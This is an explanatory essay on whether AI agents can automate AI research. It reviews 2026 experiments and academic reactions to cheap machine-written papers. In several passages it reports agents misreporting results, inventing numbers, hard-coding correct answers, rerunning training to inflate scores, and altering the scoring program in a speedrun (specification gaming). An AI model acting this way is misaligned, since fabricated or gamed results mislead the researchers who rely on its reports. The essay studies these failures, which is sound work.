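When the same grader graded all the papers, FARS's papers scored below the human papers that ICLR had rejected. But the grader is poor. It would accept about half of the rejected human papers, and it scored accepted human papers only 0.25 points above rejected ones, compared with a gap of 1.52 from human reviewers. FARS's scale also brought little benefit. Analemma's run reportedly cost $104,000, or more than $1,000 a paper, while ResearchArena's papers cost about $9 each.

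Zhang and colleagues then had other agents review each paper with access to its code and logs, and scores fell. Two members of the team also read through every paper and its files. In 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's, reported results did not match what the experiments had produced. The team concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference.

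The team left novelty out of its own inspection, partly because conferences warn reviewers against rejecting a paper for lack of novelty alone. The main weaknesses it found were invented numbers, experiments too small to show anything, and plans the agents had not carried out. These are failures of execution, which academics supposedly expect AI to master first.

Stronger models have come out since. *ScientistTwo* (September 2026) reports that 72.1% of the papers its system produced would pass the Stanford reviewer, and that they outscored the average accepted paper at ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025. The improvement over FARS is probably real, but two AI programs gave all of these scores, and one of them was the reviewer that accepts half of the papers ICLR rejects.

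### A society of 936 agents

The largest experiment so far tried to imitate a research community. In *A Society of AI Scientists*, which Samuel Schmidgall, Rehaan Ahmad and 41 co-authors posted on 19 November 2026 (Torres 2026, *No. 036*), 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, and were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. Maier (2026) gives a detailed account in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

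AI agents were good at checking work when they could run something. An agent editing the journal read the code of three submissions and found a flaw in each within 15 minutes, including a script that replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Agents that read only the text spotted the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. Agents were also poor at interpreting results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that there was no effect.

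Two comparisons with human work give quite different impressions of the novelty of AI research. In the first, two AI judges scored 202 agent studies and 202 human preprints from the same months on a ten-point scale, without knowing who wrote them. The agent studies scored about two points higher on rigour and on claiming no more than they had shown. The human papers scored 0.39 points higher on novelty and 0.30 higher on significance. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory, which had its agents replicate results in a structured way.

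The second comparison concerned continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Of 166 human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. Some 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agent studies included a fix that beat the strongest existing method. Most agents stopped after diagnosing a problem in a test they had built themselves.

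The human papers in this second comparison had all passed review at leading conferences, where reviewers complain about a lack of novelty. Nobody had filtered the agents' studies this way, which must account for part of the gap. Against ordinary preprints, the human lead in novelty was small, though AI judges' ratings of novelty are questionable. Still, a difference of 90% to 20% is too large for selection to explain easily, which gives some support to academics who believe that AI lacks new concepts. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) put novelty in its headline, although the agents' lead in rigour was about five times as large as their deficit in novelty.

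### How academics responded to cheap papers

When papers are very cheap to produce, a committee can learn little from how many a researcher has written. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes groups of agents that, within a few weeks, produced notes, drafts, proofs and code that people would need months to review. It warns that this undermines hiring, promotion and peer review, as well as the practice of counting papers. It cites a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking the AI's output.

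Machine learning conferences have mostly responded with rules about honesty. For 2026, ICLR required authors to disclose how they had used language models and held them responsible for whatever the models wrote. Invented references have become a particular concern. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found about 300 papers with such references at ACL's conferences. Half of them were at EMNLP 2025, which had accepted more than 100 of these papers. ACL found over 100 more among the papers it had accepted for 2026, and treats a reference to a non-existent paper as grounds for rejection without review.

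None of these rules would bar an AI-written paper that cites real papers and has a human author who takes responsibility for it. The organisers of Agents4Science, a 2025 conference, invited papers by AI. According to Smithsonian Magazine, they received 315, AI reviewers passed 80 of them, and people then helped choose the 48 that the conference presented. NeurIPS (2026) has scheduled a workshop for 13 December on AI in authorship and peer review.

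STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, has gone further. It lets authors and reviewers use AI, but for 2027 it limits each author to five submissions, makes submissions public under the authors' names, and asks for a video in which an author explains the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee justifies the changes by saying that AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it. Submissions have still roughly doubled, from about 800 in earlier years to 1,665.

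Other theorists want to change hiring. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) discusses a proposal from a group of faculty that committees should consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. As with the video, the reasoning is that a paper used to show that its author understood something, and committees now have to check that separately. Lemire writes in *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine* (2026) that someone who is not a high-level mathematician can now produce the equivalent of a good doctoral thesis in mathematics within weeks.

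The broadest statement came from 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, who published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* in September 2026. They accepted that AI can now solve major open problems. But they argued that solving problems had only ever been a proxy for understanding, the real goal, and that companies harm mathematics when they treat famous problems as a benchmark.

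STOC's rules, the hiring proposal and the medallists' statement come from theoretical computer science and mathematics, so they are only indirect evidence about machine learning. Theorists have had more reason to react, because AI has proved theorems they care about and a computer can check many of the proofs. Machine learning papers report experiments, and ResearchArena's papers show how much can go wrong between running experiments and writing them up. Machine learning academics can still reject most AI papers for ordinary faults, so they have had less need to say what would be missing from an AI paper without those faults.

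### Insight, understanding and the moving test

Researchers who have been pressed on what counts as research tend to name something that papers only represented. Zheng Zhang, a professor who had just described 100 machine-written papers, names insight. In his essay he argues that systems like FARS search for combinations within what people have already written. This fills gaps in existing knowledge but cannot extend its limits, he says, because that takes a new concept that others can generalise. His view matches the academic picture of research almost exactly.

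The medallists and STOC's committee require understanding, which is a different requirement from insight. An AI could in principle supply an insight that experts could recognise, but understanding in the medallists' sense has to be in people's heads. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) defends this view for science in general, arguing that even if AI systems counted as members of the scientific community, their understanding would not add to humanity's. One objection is that scientists have always relied on results they don't personally understand. The reply is that somebody understood those results, whereas nobody would understand some AI output.

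If research means the growth of human understanding, no AI can automate it alone, however capable it becomes. An academic who has this definition in mind and answers "not for decades" when asked about automating AI research is not really forecasting AI's progress, and could still expect AI to write most papers and build most new models within a few years.

Critics reply that the test moves each time an AI passes it. Academics first doubted that reviewers would recommend an AI's paper. After the AI Scientist, they could object that a workshop is not a main conference, and after Zochi, they could object that people had helped. Zheng Zhang's essay shows how easily this happens. He admits he was badly wrong to predict, a few years ago, that AI for science would be a passing ripple. In the same essay, he discusses ten mathematical problems that OpenAI's AI solved this summer, each open for at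 least a decade. He writes that these solutions still only fill in the floor, because people had posed the problems.

The charge is fair against only some of the objections. Test problems that leak into the training data, or numbers that no experiment produced, would sink a human paper too, so raising them doesn't change the standard. Academics also had doubts about acceptance long before AI could write a paper, as the 2014 experiment shows, even though hiring committees went on counting papers. But requiring a concept beyond everything already written sets a much higher standard than researchers in the field apply to each other. Most of the ICLR submissions that Schopf and Färber graded would fail it too.

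Neither side could change the test if someone chose the question and the judges before the AI began. Shadow evaluations come close to this, because the agent works on the research question from an unpublished paper and that paper's authors grade its output.

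## AI agents given a researcher's open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) introduced shadow evaluations and tried them on two papers that human teams had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. Neither paper was public, so the agents could not have seen the answers in training or looked them up. Authors from those teams graded the agents' work. They had spent months on the same questions, while an ordinary reviewer has a few hours and may not know the subject well.

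### The questions and the setup

David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK government's AI Security Institute supplied the question of whether developers could change a language model's personality by editing its weights, the numbers that training sets. Developers can already make a chatbot more formal or more cautious by instructing it or by adjusting the signals inside it while it runs. Africa and Voudouris also asked whether traits edited through the weights would behave like directions in a space, which can be measured and combined. The agent had to produce a method, evidence on whether the traits were independent, and a test of whether a trait also changed behaviour that the training had not targeted.

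Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto supplied the other question, about TabPFN and similar models. These models read a table of rows with known answers, such as patients and their diagnoses, and predict the answers for new rows without further training. If the new rows differ from the old ones, accuracy can fall without anyone noticing, because the true answers often arrive late. The agent had to build a method that raises an alert when accuracy has dropped, but not when the data has changed harmlessly, for instance because a hospital now records temperature in other units. It also had to explain why the method depended on this type of model and would not work just as well on an ordinary classifier.

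Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It had $3,000 to spend on model use, further credit for GPUs, its own computer and access to the open web. It could start copies of itself to handle parts of the work and check how much money and time it had left. One copy acted as referee and saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. Kirgis and colleagues also told the agents to consult three outside AI reviewing programs. The agents had 120 hours, and the researchers later added 24 more.

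### One run from first ideas to final draft

The agent working on the alarm started well, coming up with six approaches. Several used signals inside the model, such as which of the known rows the model attends to when it makes a prediction. The human authors thought the agent's starting ideas resembled their own early attempts.

The agent then tested the six ideas in small experiments, mostly on data it had altered to imitate a change. All six failed, and it gave up on them within fourteen hours, with more than 100 hours left. It never went back to look for a seventh idea or consider whether the tests had been too weak. It decided that no alarm based on the model's internal signals could beat a general one, and set out to write a paper arguing this.

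Kirgis and colleagues had seen agents settle on a finding too early in pilot runs. To prevent this, the scaffold barred the agent from writing for the first 48 hours unless another copy of the model judged that the agent had explored enough. The agent kept exploring into the second day, but it still committed to its main finding about 40 hours earlier than it had planned.

Much of the agent's later work was competent. Four GPU machines it had rented kept crashing, and it traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. When repeating the experiments on another model for tables seemed to overturn the negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. It took its draft through ten rounds of AI review and revision and received a weak reject each time.

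The agent declared the work finished with three and a half of the original 120 hours left, and its closing report listed what it would do with more time. Kirgis and colleagues gave it another day, and it kept working on the same paper. It submitted the final draft with two hours left. Its own referee still recommended a weak reject at that point, and 59% of the $3,000 budget was unspent.

The paper claimed that the model's internals gave no advantage in detecting harmful changes, and offered a simpler alarm based on how confident the model's predictions were. Nguyen agreed from experience that the signals the agent had tried do not work, but he called it a "huge leap" to conclude from a few failures that no internal signal could. On artificial changes, the simpler alarm beat two published methods and scored 0.76, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On real changes it scored 0.60, and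 the paper did not compare it with those methods. Nguyen also thought the alarm was either an existing method or part of one.

### The grades

Africa and Nguyen filled in NeurIPS review forms, and both recommended rejection.

| Criterion | Personality paper | Alarm paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
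| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Originality was the agents' highest mark on the personality paper and tied for highest on the alarm paper, which suggests that a lack of original insight was not their main weakness. Both graders said the work leaned heavily on earlier research, but they gave lower marks overall for quality and clarity. Two reviews can't settle much, though ResearchArena's papers also failed mostly on execution.

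The personality agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. The first gave some positive results, and after five hours the agent dropped the other two. It had set out to show that traits carry over to behaviour outside the training, but gave this up after one early test found no effect. It then tested the negative finding on several larger models. Later it ran a rival technique with the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim.

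Africa mostly objected to choices the agent made early on. It picked five traits by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical), and the results did not extend to ten. It measured a trait by counting words from a list after training the model on text full of such words, so the method may have guaranteed part of the measured success. Africa did find it interesting that a model trained on the style of a misbehaving AI picked up the style without the misbehaviour, which was unexpected given other research on such training.

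### Engineering without judgement

The agents did all the engineering the projects needed. They surveyed the literature, debugged GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments, fetched reviews by email and typeset the papers. People stepped in to work around a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. Otherwise they only helped with chores such as providing passwords. In an earlier test by the same group, a similar agent built and shipped an iPhone app on its own. An academic who thinks research is mostly coding and running experiments would have to conclude that these agents could nearly do research.

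The agents failed when they had to judge what the experiments meant. Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs and describe five kinds of failure. One was poor judgement about what a publishable result requires, as the agents readily drew conclusions from small, artificial or hand-picked datasets.

The agents also responded unimaginatively to criticism. Their AI referee raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later, including the hand-picked traits and the doubtful word count. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats until the paper was honest but had little substance. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one. Both agents gave too much weight to the Stanford reviewing program, which recommended accepting early drafts and would accept about half of the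 human-written papers that ICLR rejected.

Neither agent backtracked far enough. They reran experiments and added checks, but they did not abandon a failing approach and start again, though they could have given the question to a fresh copy with no memory of the failed attempts. The personality agent came closest when it ran a nine-hour test of a new method in the extra day. The test failed, and the agent wrote up the result.

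The agents also managed their resources poorly. The personality agent used just over a third of its model budget and the alarm agent about 40%, although their instructions encouraged them to use the rest. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents misjudge time because they learned from human writing. An agent can reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but may plan as if it worked at a person's speed.

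Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions over the days. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, which alone would have led NeurIPS to reject them without review. One agent never used its credit for the best reviewing program. The OpenClaw bug may have made this worse, since it forced the alarm agent to restart from its notes 14 times and the personality agent five times. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that it mattered, because the run with more restarts failed in the same way as the run with fewer. But both runs had restarts, so the comparison is weak.

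These agents did not make their results look better than they were, unlike the agents in Epoch AI's test, which reran training until they got a good score. Copies of the model invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught it each time. If anything, the agents gave up too readily on a claim that might have been worth saving.

Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about the cause. Some see a lack of creativity, some poor reasoning, and others "epistemic lock-in", meaning that the agent settled on a conclusion and could not abandon it. Only a lack of creativity is close to what academics mean by missing insight. If lock-in was the cause, even an agent with good ideas might fail, and better instructions or a better scaffold might help.

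### A second model and scaffold

To check whether OpenClaw had caused the problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own scaffold. They added a fresh review of the agent's draft and a loop that restarted the agent whenever it stopped early.

This agent, by contrast, spent its $3,000 too quickly, using it up in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, and by the time it began testing a promising one at a larger scale, it had only a few hundred dollars left to write the paper. The experiments were again too small, the contribution was not new, and the draft had badly formatted figures and no appendices. The agent improved on Opus 4.8 in one respect, by finding and using real data that had changed over time.

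Kirgis and colleagues tried other ways to improve the agents' work, with mixed results. Extended reasoning clearly helped, since two pilot runs with it switched off in Opus 4.8 had produced papers too poor to send to the graders. They also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold using the pilot logs, but it made sweeping changes based on a single run, much the same mistake the research agents had made.

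### Forecasts collected beforehand

Before sharing any results, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators who knew the setup but not the research questions what they expected. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that the authors would give a paper a weak accept or better. Two put it at 10% or less, and one at 95%. Seven thought a failure would most likely come from a lack of creativity and judgement, and one thought it would come from execution.

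The forecasters were too pessimistic about the engineering. Of the eleven who answered a question about specific mishaps, nine expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not fix, which did not happen. Seven expected selective reporting of results, but Kirgis and colleagues found none. The forecasters did better on shortcuts, which ten of the twelve expected.

Two rejections are modest evidence against optimism about the agents. Suppose one forecaster gave them a 50% chance of acceptance on each paper and another gave them 10%. If the two outcomes were independent, the optimist would have expected a double rejection with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the pessimist with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The result therefore favours the pessimist by a little over three to one. A reader who had thought the two equally likely to be right would now give the pessimist about a 76%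 chance. The same model and scaffold produced both papers, so the outcomes were not independent and the true shift should be smaller.

### An academic test of research

Shadow evaluations closely follow the academic view of research. Each task starts from an open question that researchers thought worth a paper. The agent must answer with a paper, which experts score for originality and significance on a conference form. An agent that built a useful dataset, or made the existing software twice as fast, would have got little credit. The agents also could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which Kirgis and colleagues admit may have pushed them towards papers about negative results.

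The alarm question required more than most conference rules do, because the method had to exploit what is special about one type of model. A hospital would use an alarm that worked on every model, but such an alarm would not have met this requirement. The agent's general alarm did poorly on real data, so it would not have suited a hospital either.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the questions. Africa wrote in a side comment on the form that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", a complaint a blind reviewer could not have made. He and Voudouris were also among the forecasters, and Stephan Rabanser, a member of the core team that ran the study, is an author of the human paper about alarms. But the AI referee, which had never seen the human papers, raised several of the same objections. Bias can hardly explain a grade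 of 1 or 2 out of 6 for papers with faults like these, though it might matter a great deal for a borderline paper.

A more serious limit is the small sample of two questions, both from empirical machine learning, which provides little evidence about theory or routine extensions of published work. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself to runaway superintelligence, and they accept that this could have affected both the study's design and their reading of the logs. They published their logs for the project whose human paper is now public, and say in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they would like committed opponents to join the next round. They also concede that progress at frontier labs may not depend on research of this kind.

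#### Criticism and later tests

Outside critics have mostly blamed the scaffold. In a Chinese version of *Nature*'s report on the study, carried by Huxiu, outside experts suggested that tighter controls on the agent would have fixed some of the problems. A reader of the essay by Kirgis and colleagues objected that a scaffold can handle budgeting time, consulting reviewers and deciding when work is good enough, so the test measured the scaffold as much as the model. The Codex rerun only partly answers this objection, because Kirgis and colleagues put less work into the Codex scaffold than into OpenClaw.

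*The Life of a Negative Result*, an essay that reanalyses the published logs, argues that the agents had enough ideas but mishandled failed experiments. An experiment can fail because the idea is wrong, the code has a bug, chance hid the effect, or some other setting was unsuitable. A good researcher works out which it was and notes what would justify trying again. The essay suggests rerunning a shadow evaluation with the same model and a scaffold that enforces this routine. If the resulting papers were much better, lack of insight would be a poor explanation for the original failures.

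Kirgis and colleagues planned reruns with more papers and with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, but they had apparently published none by early December. The models they tested are out of date. Anthropic also limits what Fable 5 can do in frontier AI research, so an outside test of that model may understate what the company's own staff can do with it.

*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat. Scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished follow-up to their own work, with a list of conditions that a good paper on it must meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, in fields from plasma physics to machine learning for science. None of the 135 papers met every condition, though that is a demanding standard. More worryingly, 114 failed an integrity check, mostly because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted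 its own records. The honesty that Kirgis and colleagues observed may therefore not be typical of agents doing open-ended work.

### Tasks that a program can score

Agents do much better at many tasks that a program can score. In one version of the NanoGPT speedrun, competitors try to train a model to a fixed quality in as few steps as possible, changing only the optimizer and a few related settings. For Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents, one using Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, worked on this for two weeks and made about 10,000 training runs. The Opus agent needed 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990.

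People intervened about 100 times on the speedrun, mostly to check on the work but sometimes to correct it. Agents stopped early here too. In its first run, the Opus agent was idle for about 22 hours after saying it had run out of options. Agents therefore leave resources unused on the speedrun as well as in open-ended research, but on the speedrun the researchers could see from the score that there was more to gain, and they told the agent to continue.

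Prime Intellect also ran a version with the same task and scoring program in which every idea had to pass a check for novelty, so the agents could no longer combine tricks from the public leaderboard and published papers. They failed to improve on the baseline. This is about the most direct test so far of the academic claim that current agents are weak at new concepts, and it supports that claim. Comparing the two versions also shows how far agents can get without new concepts.

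In August, the company gave 18 models the same kind of task without internet access, for up to eight days on eight GPUs. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps and the best human entry took 2,600. Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 81.7% of the gap. According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, none of the 153 runs found a fundamentally new method, and nearly all the models had the same good ideas.

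Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, and Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and retried failed ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Fable 5 looked for pairs of changes that hurt performance separately but improved it together. Like the weaker models, the agents in the shadow evaluations gave up on ideas too soon, and they had no score to show them the mistake. Two runs of the same model ended about 54 steps apart after a day, so only large differences between models are meaningful.

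Scoring agents can also lead them to cheat. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar contest to train an image classifier quickly. Fable set a new best time. All the models tried to change what the program measured, Fable most persistently.

Anthropic has used a scored task for AI safety research. In its automated weak-to-strong researcher, several agents worked in parallel on training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it, a situation meant to resemble people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Kirgis and colleagues list it among the experiments in which agents outperformed human experts, though the comparison with people was limited. A university group could publish work on the same problem.

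#### When a score is not enough

Agents have also done badly on some tasks with a score. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five prominent conference papers from 2025 and removed each paper's new method, leaving the data, the older methods for comparison and the scoring program. An agent using GPT-5 had one GPU and up to a day to invent something better than the older methods. It succeeded in one of 15 attempts, and on average it completed 26.5% of the smaller tasks that made up the projects. The one success, though, also beat the method in the original paper, which ICML had singled out. Claude Code and Codex, with models from late 2025, were similarly unreliable.

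Like Kirgis and colleagues, Garikaparthi and colleagues found the agent impatient, poor at using its time and too confident in weak hypotheses. Their models were older and had budgets of only about $10 to $20 per attempt, so newer agents with more time might do considerably better. But Epoch AI's test used newer models with larger budgets, and it was also scored.

| Task | Scored by | What the agents had to supply | Result |
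|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun, May | Program | Any improvement | Beat the human record |
| The same, with a novelty rule | Program, after a novelty check | A new optimizer idea | No improvement |
| NanoGPT speedrun, August | Program | Any improvement, without internet | Best model closed 81.7% of the gap |
| ResearchGym | Program | A method better than the older ones | 1 success in 15 attempts |
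| Epoch AI's test (Owen and Bye) | Program | A new post-training method | At most 15% of the human gains |
| Shadow evaluations | The papers' authors | An answer and a publishable paper | 2/6 and 1/6 |

These results suggest that an agent's success depends less on whether a program can score the task than on whether the agent can reach the goal by improving something that already works. In the speedrun, each small gain counts and the next experiment builds on it. In ResearchGym and Epoch AI's test, the agent had a numerical target but needed a method that would produce a large gain in one step.

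## Whether automating research requires automating original insight

The agents in these tests did best when they could improve something that already worked, and did badly when they needed one large new step. This gives academics a reason to expect automation to come late only if AI progress depends on such steps. Progress may depend more on many small improvements or on compute, and AI may learn to take the large steps itself.

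### The case for insight as the limit

Karpathy's agent could run 700 experiments in two days because a person had already decided that training time was worth reducing and had given it a way to measure the result. Tuning would not have led it to ask whether the field should care about something else. On this view, choosing a question is a different kind of work from answering it, and even a perfect answer is worthless if the question was badly chosen.

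The field's history gives the argument some support. In 2017, Melis and colleagues showed that careful tuning could make an older type of language model outperform its successors. The same year, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and models built on it soon outperformed even the best-tuned models of the older type. A tireless agent set to work on language models in 2016 would probably have produced excellent models of the older type, but not the transformer.

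In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, described science as the closest thing to a self-improving system that anyone has observed, since its results include better tools for further research. Yet he thought scientific progress had been roughly linear while the resources devoted to it grew exponentially, because discoveries get harder as a field ages, large groups of researchers struggle to share what they know, and improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. He also doubted that a lack of intelligence was what limited progress, because most people with extraordinary IQs never make an extraordinary discovery.

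Chollet's argument applies to anything that fails to speed up, not only to insight. His evidence also comes from communities of people, who take decades to train and cannot copy themselves. An academic can still combine his argument with the point about questions, and conclude that if people must keep supplying the questions and the judgement, they will set the pace however fast everything else becomes. Among economists, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give AI's "lack of taste" as an example of why a shortage of human researchers could hold back progress. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. They name the mathematician Terence Tao and Karpathy among those who have remarked that agents so far pick only the low-hanging fruit.

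Other academics expect automation soon. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI is on track to automate most AI R&D within a few years, and possibly all of it. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, three of the most honoured university researchers in the field, alongside staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They are not a random sample of researchers, but they show that academics in machine learning do not all expect automation to come late.

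### How much of the work stays at human speed

If AI can't automate the judgement in research, Amdahl's law implies that the time people spend on it limits how much faster the whole project can go. For example, an AI might work ten times faster than people on a project that would take them 100 days. If people must still do 20 days of the work, the other 80 days shrink to 8 and the project takes 28 days, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. If people must do 60 days of the work, the other 40 shrink to 4 and the project takes 64 days, a speed-up of about 1.6 times.

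| Share of work at human speed (assumed) | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The shares are assumptions, and people will choose different ones depending on what they count as research. Someone who thinks of coding, debugging and watching runs might choose 5% or 20%. Someone who includes reading, interpreting odd results and arguing about what to try next might choose 60%. The two could agree completely about what the AI can do, yet the first would call it transformative and the second modest. The person who chose 60% would also be right to care little about better coding agents, because even an infinitely fast agent would help hardly more than one that is ten times faster.

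The researchers Owen interviewed said that planning took little of their time, which points towards the smaller shares. But a stage that takes little time can still be indispensable. Suppose a professor needs one day to settle on a question and a student needs nineteen to test it. If testing becomes ten times faster, the project takes 2.9 days, and the group should finish almost seven times as many projects, provided the professor can come up with an equally good question every 2.9 days. If good questions occur to the professor only about once a month, the group will still finish one good project a month, and its other projects will address worse questions. Records of the time spent on planning don't include the wait for a good question.

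The answer depends on what "automating AI research" means. An AI that cannot do the one day's work in twenty that takes original insight has not replaced the professor. If the aim is to speed up progress, leaving that day's work to a human causes little delay as long as good ideas are plentiful. The academic inference is therefore sound for replacing researchers completely, but it applies to speeding up AI only if good ideas are scarce.

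### Progress by small steps

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Automating AI Research* (May 2026) that AI may not need to invent radical ideas to automate AI research. He believes it cannot yet invent such ideas, but he thinks most AI research is closer to building with Lego than to discovering general relativity. Researchers take a system that works, scale up its data or compute, see what breaks, fix it and scale it again. He mentions two exceptions, the transformer and the mixture-of-experts design, in which a model uses only some of its parts for each input. He estimated at least a 60% chance that an AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

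In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Clark and Marina Favaro respond to the academic objection. They grant that it is unclear whether current methods can produce good judgement about which problems matter, but reply that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart. Even if Claude never acquires research taste, they argue, people can spend their time on the "single-digit fraction" of the work that consists of setting direction (the top row of the table above) while Claude does the rest. They do not say how they arrived at the fraction, and Anthropic sells Claude.

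Anthropic's tests show how good models have become at the small steps. One test asks a model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Favaro and Clark warn that the starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so a 52-fold speed-up shouldn't be expected in real training runs. On PostTrainBench, where agents adapt small open models to score better on standard tests, Clark reports that the best agents reached 25 to 28% by April, compared with 51% for versions made by human teams.

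In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between a weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. AI agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

The rarity of new paradigms is weak evidence about how much they matter. Suppose a design leaves room for five years of improvement at human speed, and AI makes those improvements ten times faster. The field makes five years of progress in six months and then stops until somebody has the next idea. If that idea still takes five years to arrive, the field ends the five years where it would have been without AI, though it has had the better models for longer.

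Nobody knows how much further the transformer design can be improved, but the gains so far have been large. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the field made all of those gains without replacing that design. This supports Clark's view, although "small steps" covers a wide range. One of these steps was the new optimizer Muon, which academics would call an idea. Many medium-sized ideas may fall into a class that neither side describes well.

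### Ideas and the cost of testing them

Lab researchers who doubt a runaway speed-up often give a different reason, that experiments take time and compute. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times faster than a person, had replaced each member of staff, giving 900 times as much thinking. The researchers guessed that AI progress would go 2 to 20 times faster. By Amdahl's law, those answers imply that about 5% to 50% of the process cannot be sped up by extra thinking.

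Most of the five took that part to be running experiments, not coming up with the ideas behind them. One said that experiments were already waiting for compute. They also disagreed about how much more researchers could get from the same compute by thinking better. One held that people already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much anyone could improve. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so better selection could help a lot. The researchers gave these answers in March 2024, before capable agents existed. Forethought found the researchers through its own contacts and considers them most representative of people who expect fast progress.

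Small experiments would gain the most, because they are limited mainly by the time needed to code them. This should help universities more than labs, but some of the results would not carry over to larger models. One interviewee noted that training a model on human feedback, the method that made chatbots usable, might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works on GPT-3. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms for the first stage of training have improved by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at frontier scale. If that is right, a researcher who works only with small models sees only the slower progress.

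Scientists outside AI also report that testing has become the constraint. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Respondents said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. Favaro and Clark describe something similar at Anthropic, where employees working with Claude produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, and human code review has become a bottleneck.

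A backlog of untested hypotheses is some evidence against the view that ideas are the scarce input, but it doesn't refute that view, because the backlog may contain very few good ideas. A backlog also makes judgement more valuable, since a lab that can test only one idea in ten must pick the right one. Compute and taste are partly substitutes, because a lab can make up for poor taste by testing everything. The scarcer compute becomes, the more progress depends on taste, and the more the labs' own explanation of slow progress starts to resemble the academic one.

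### Insight on problems that people have posed

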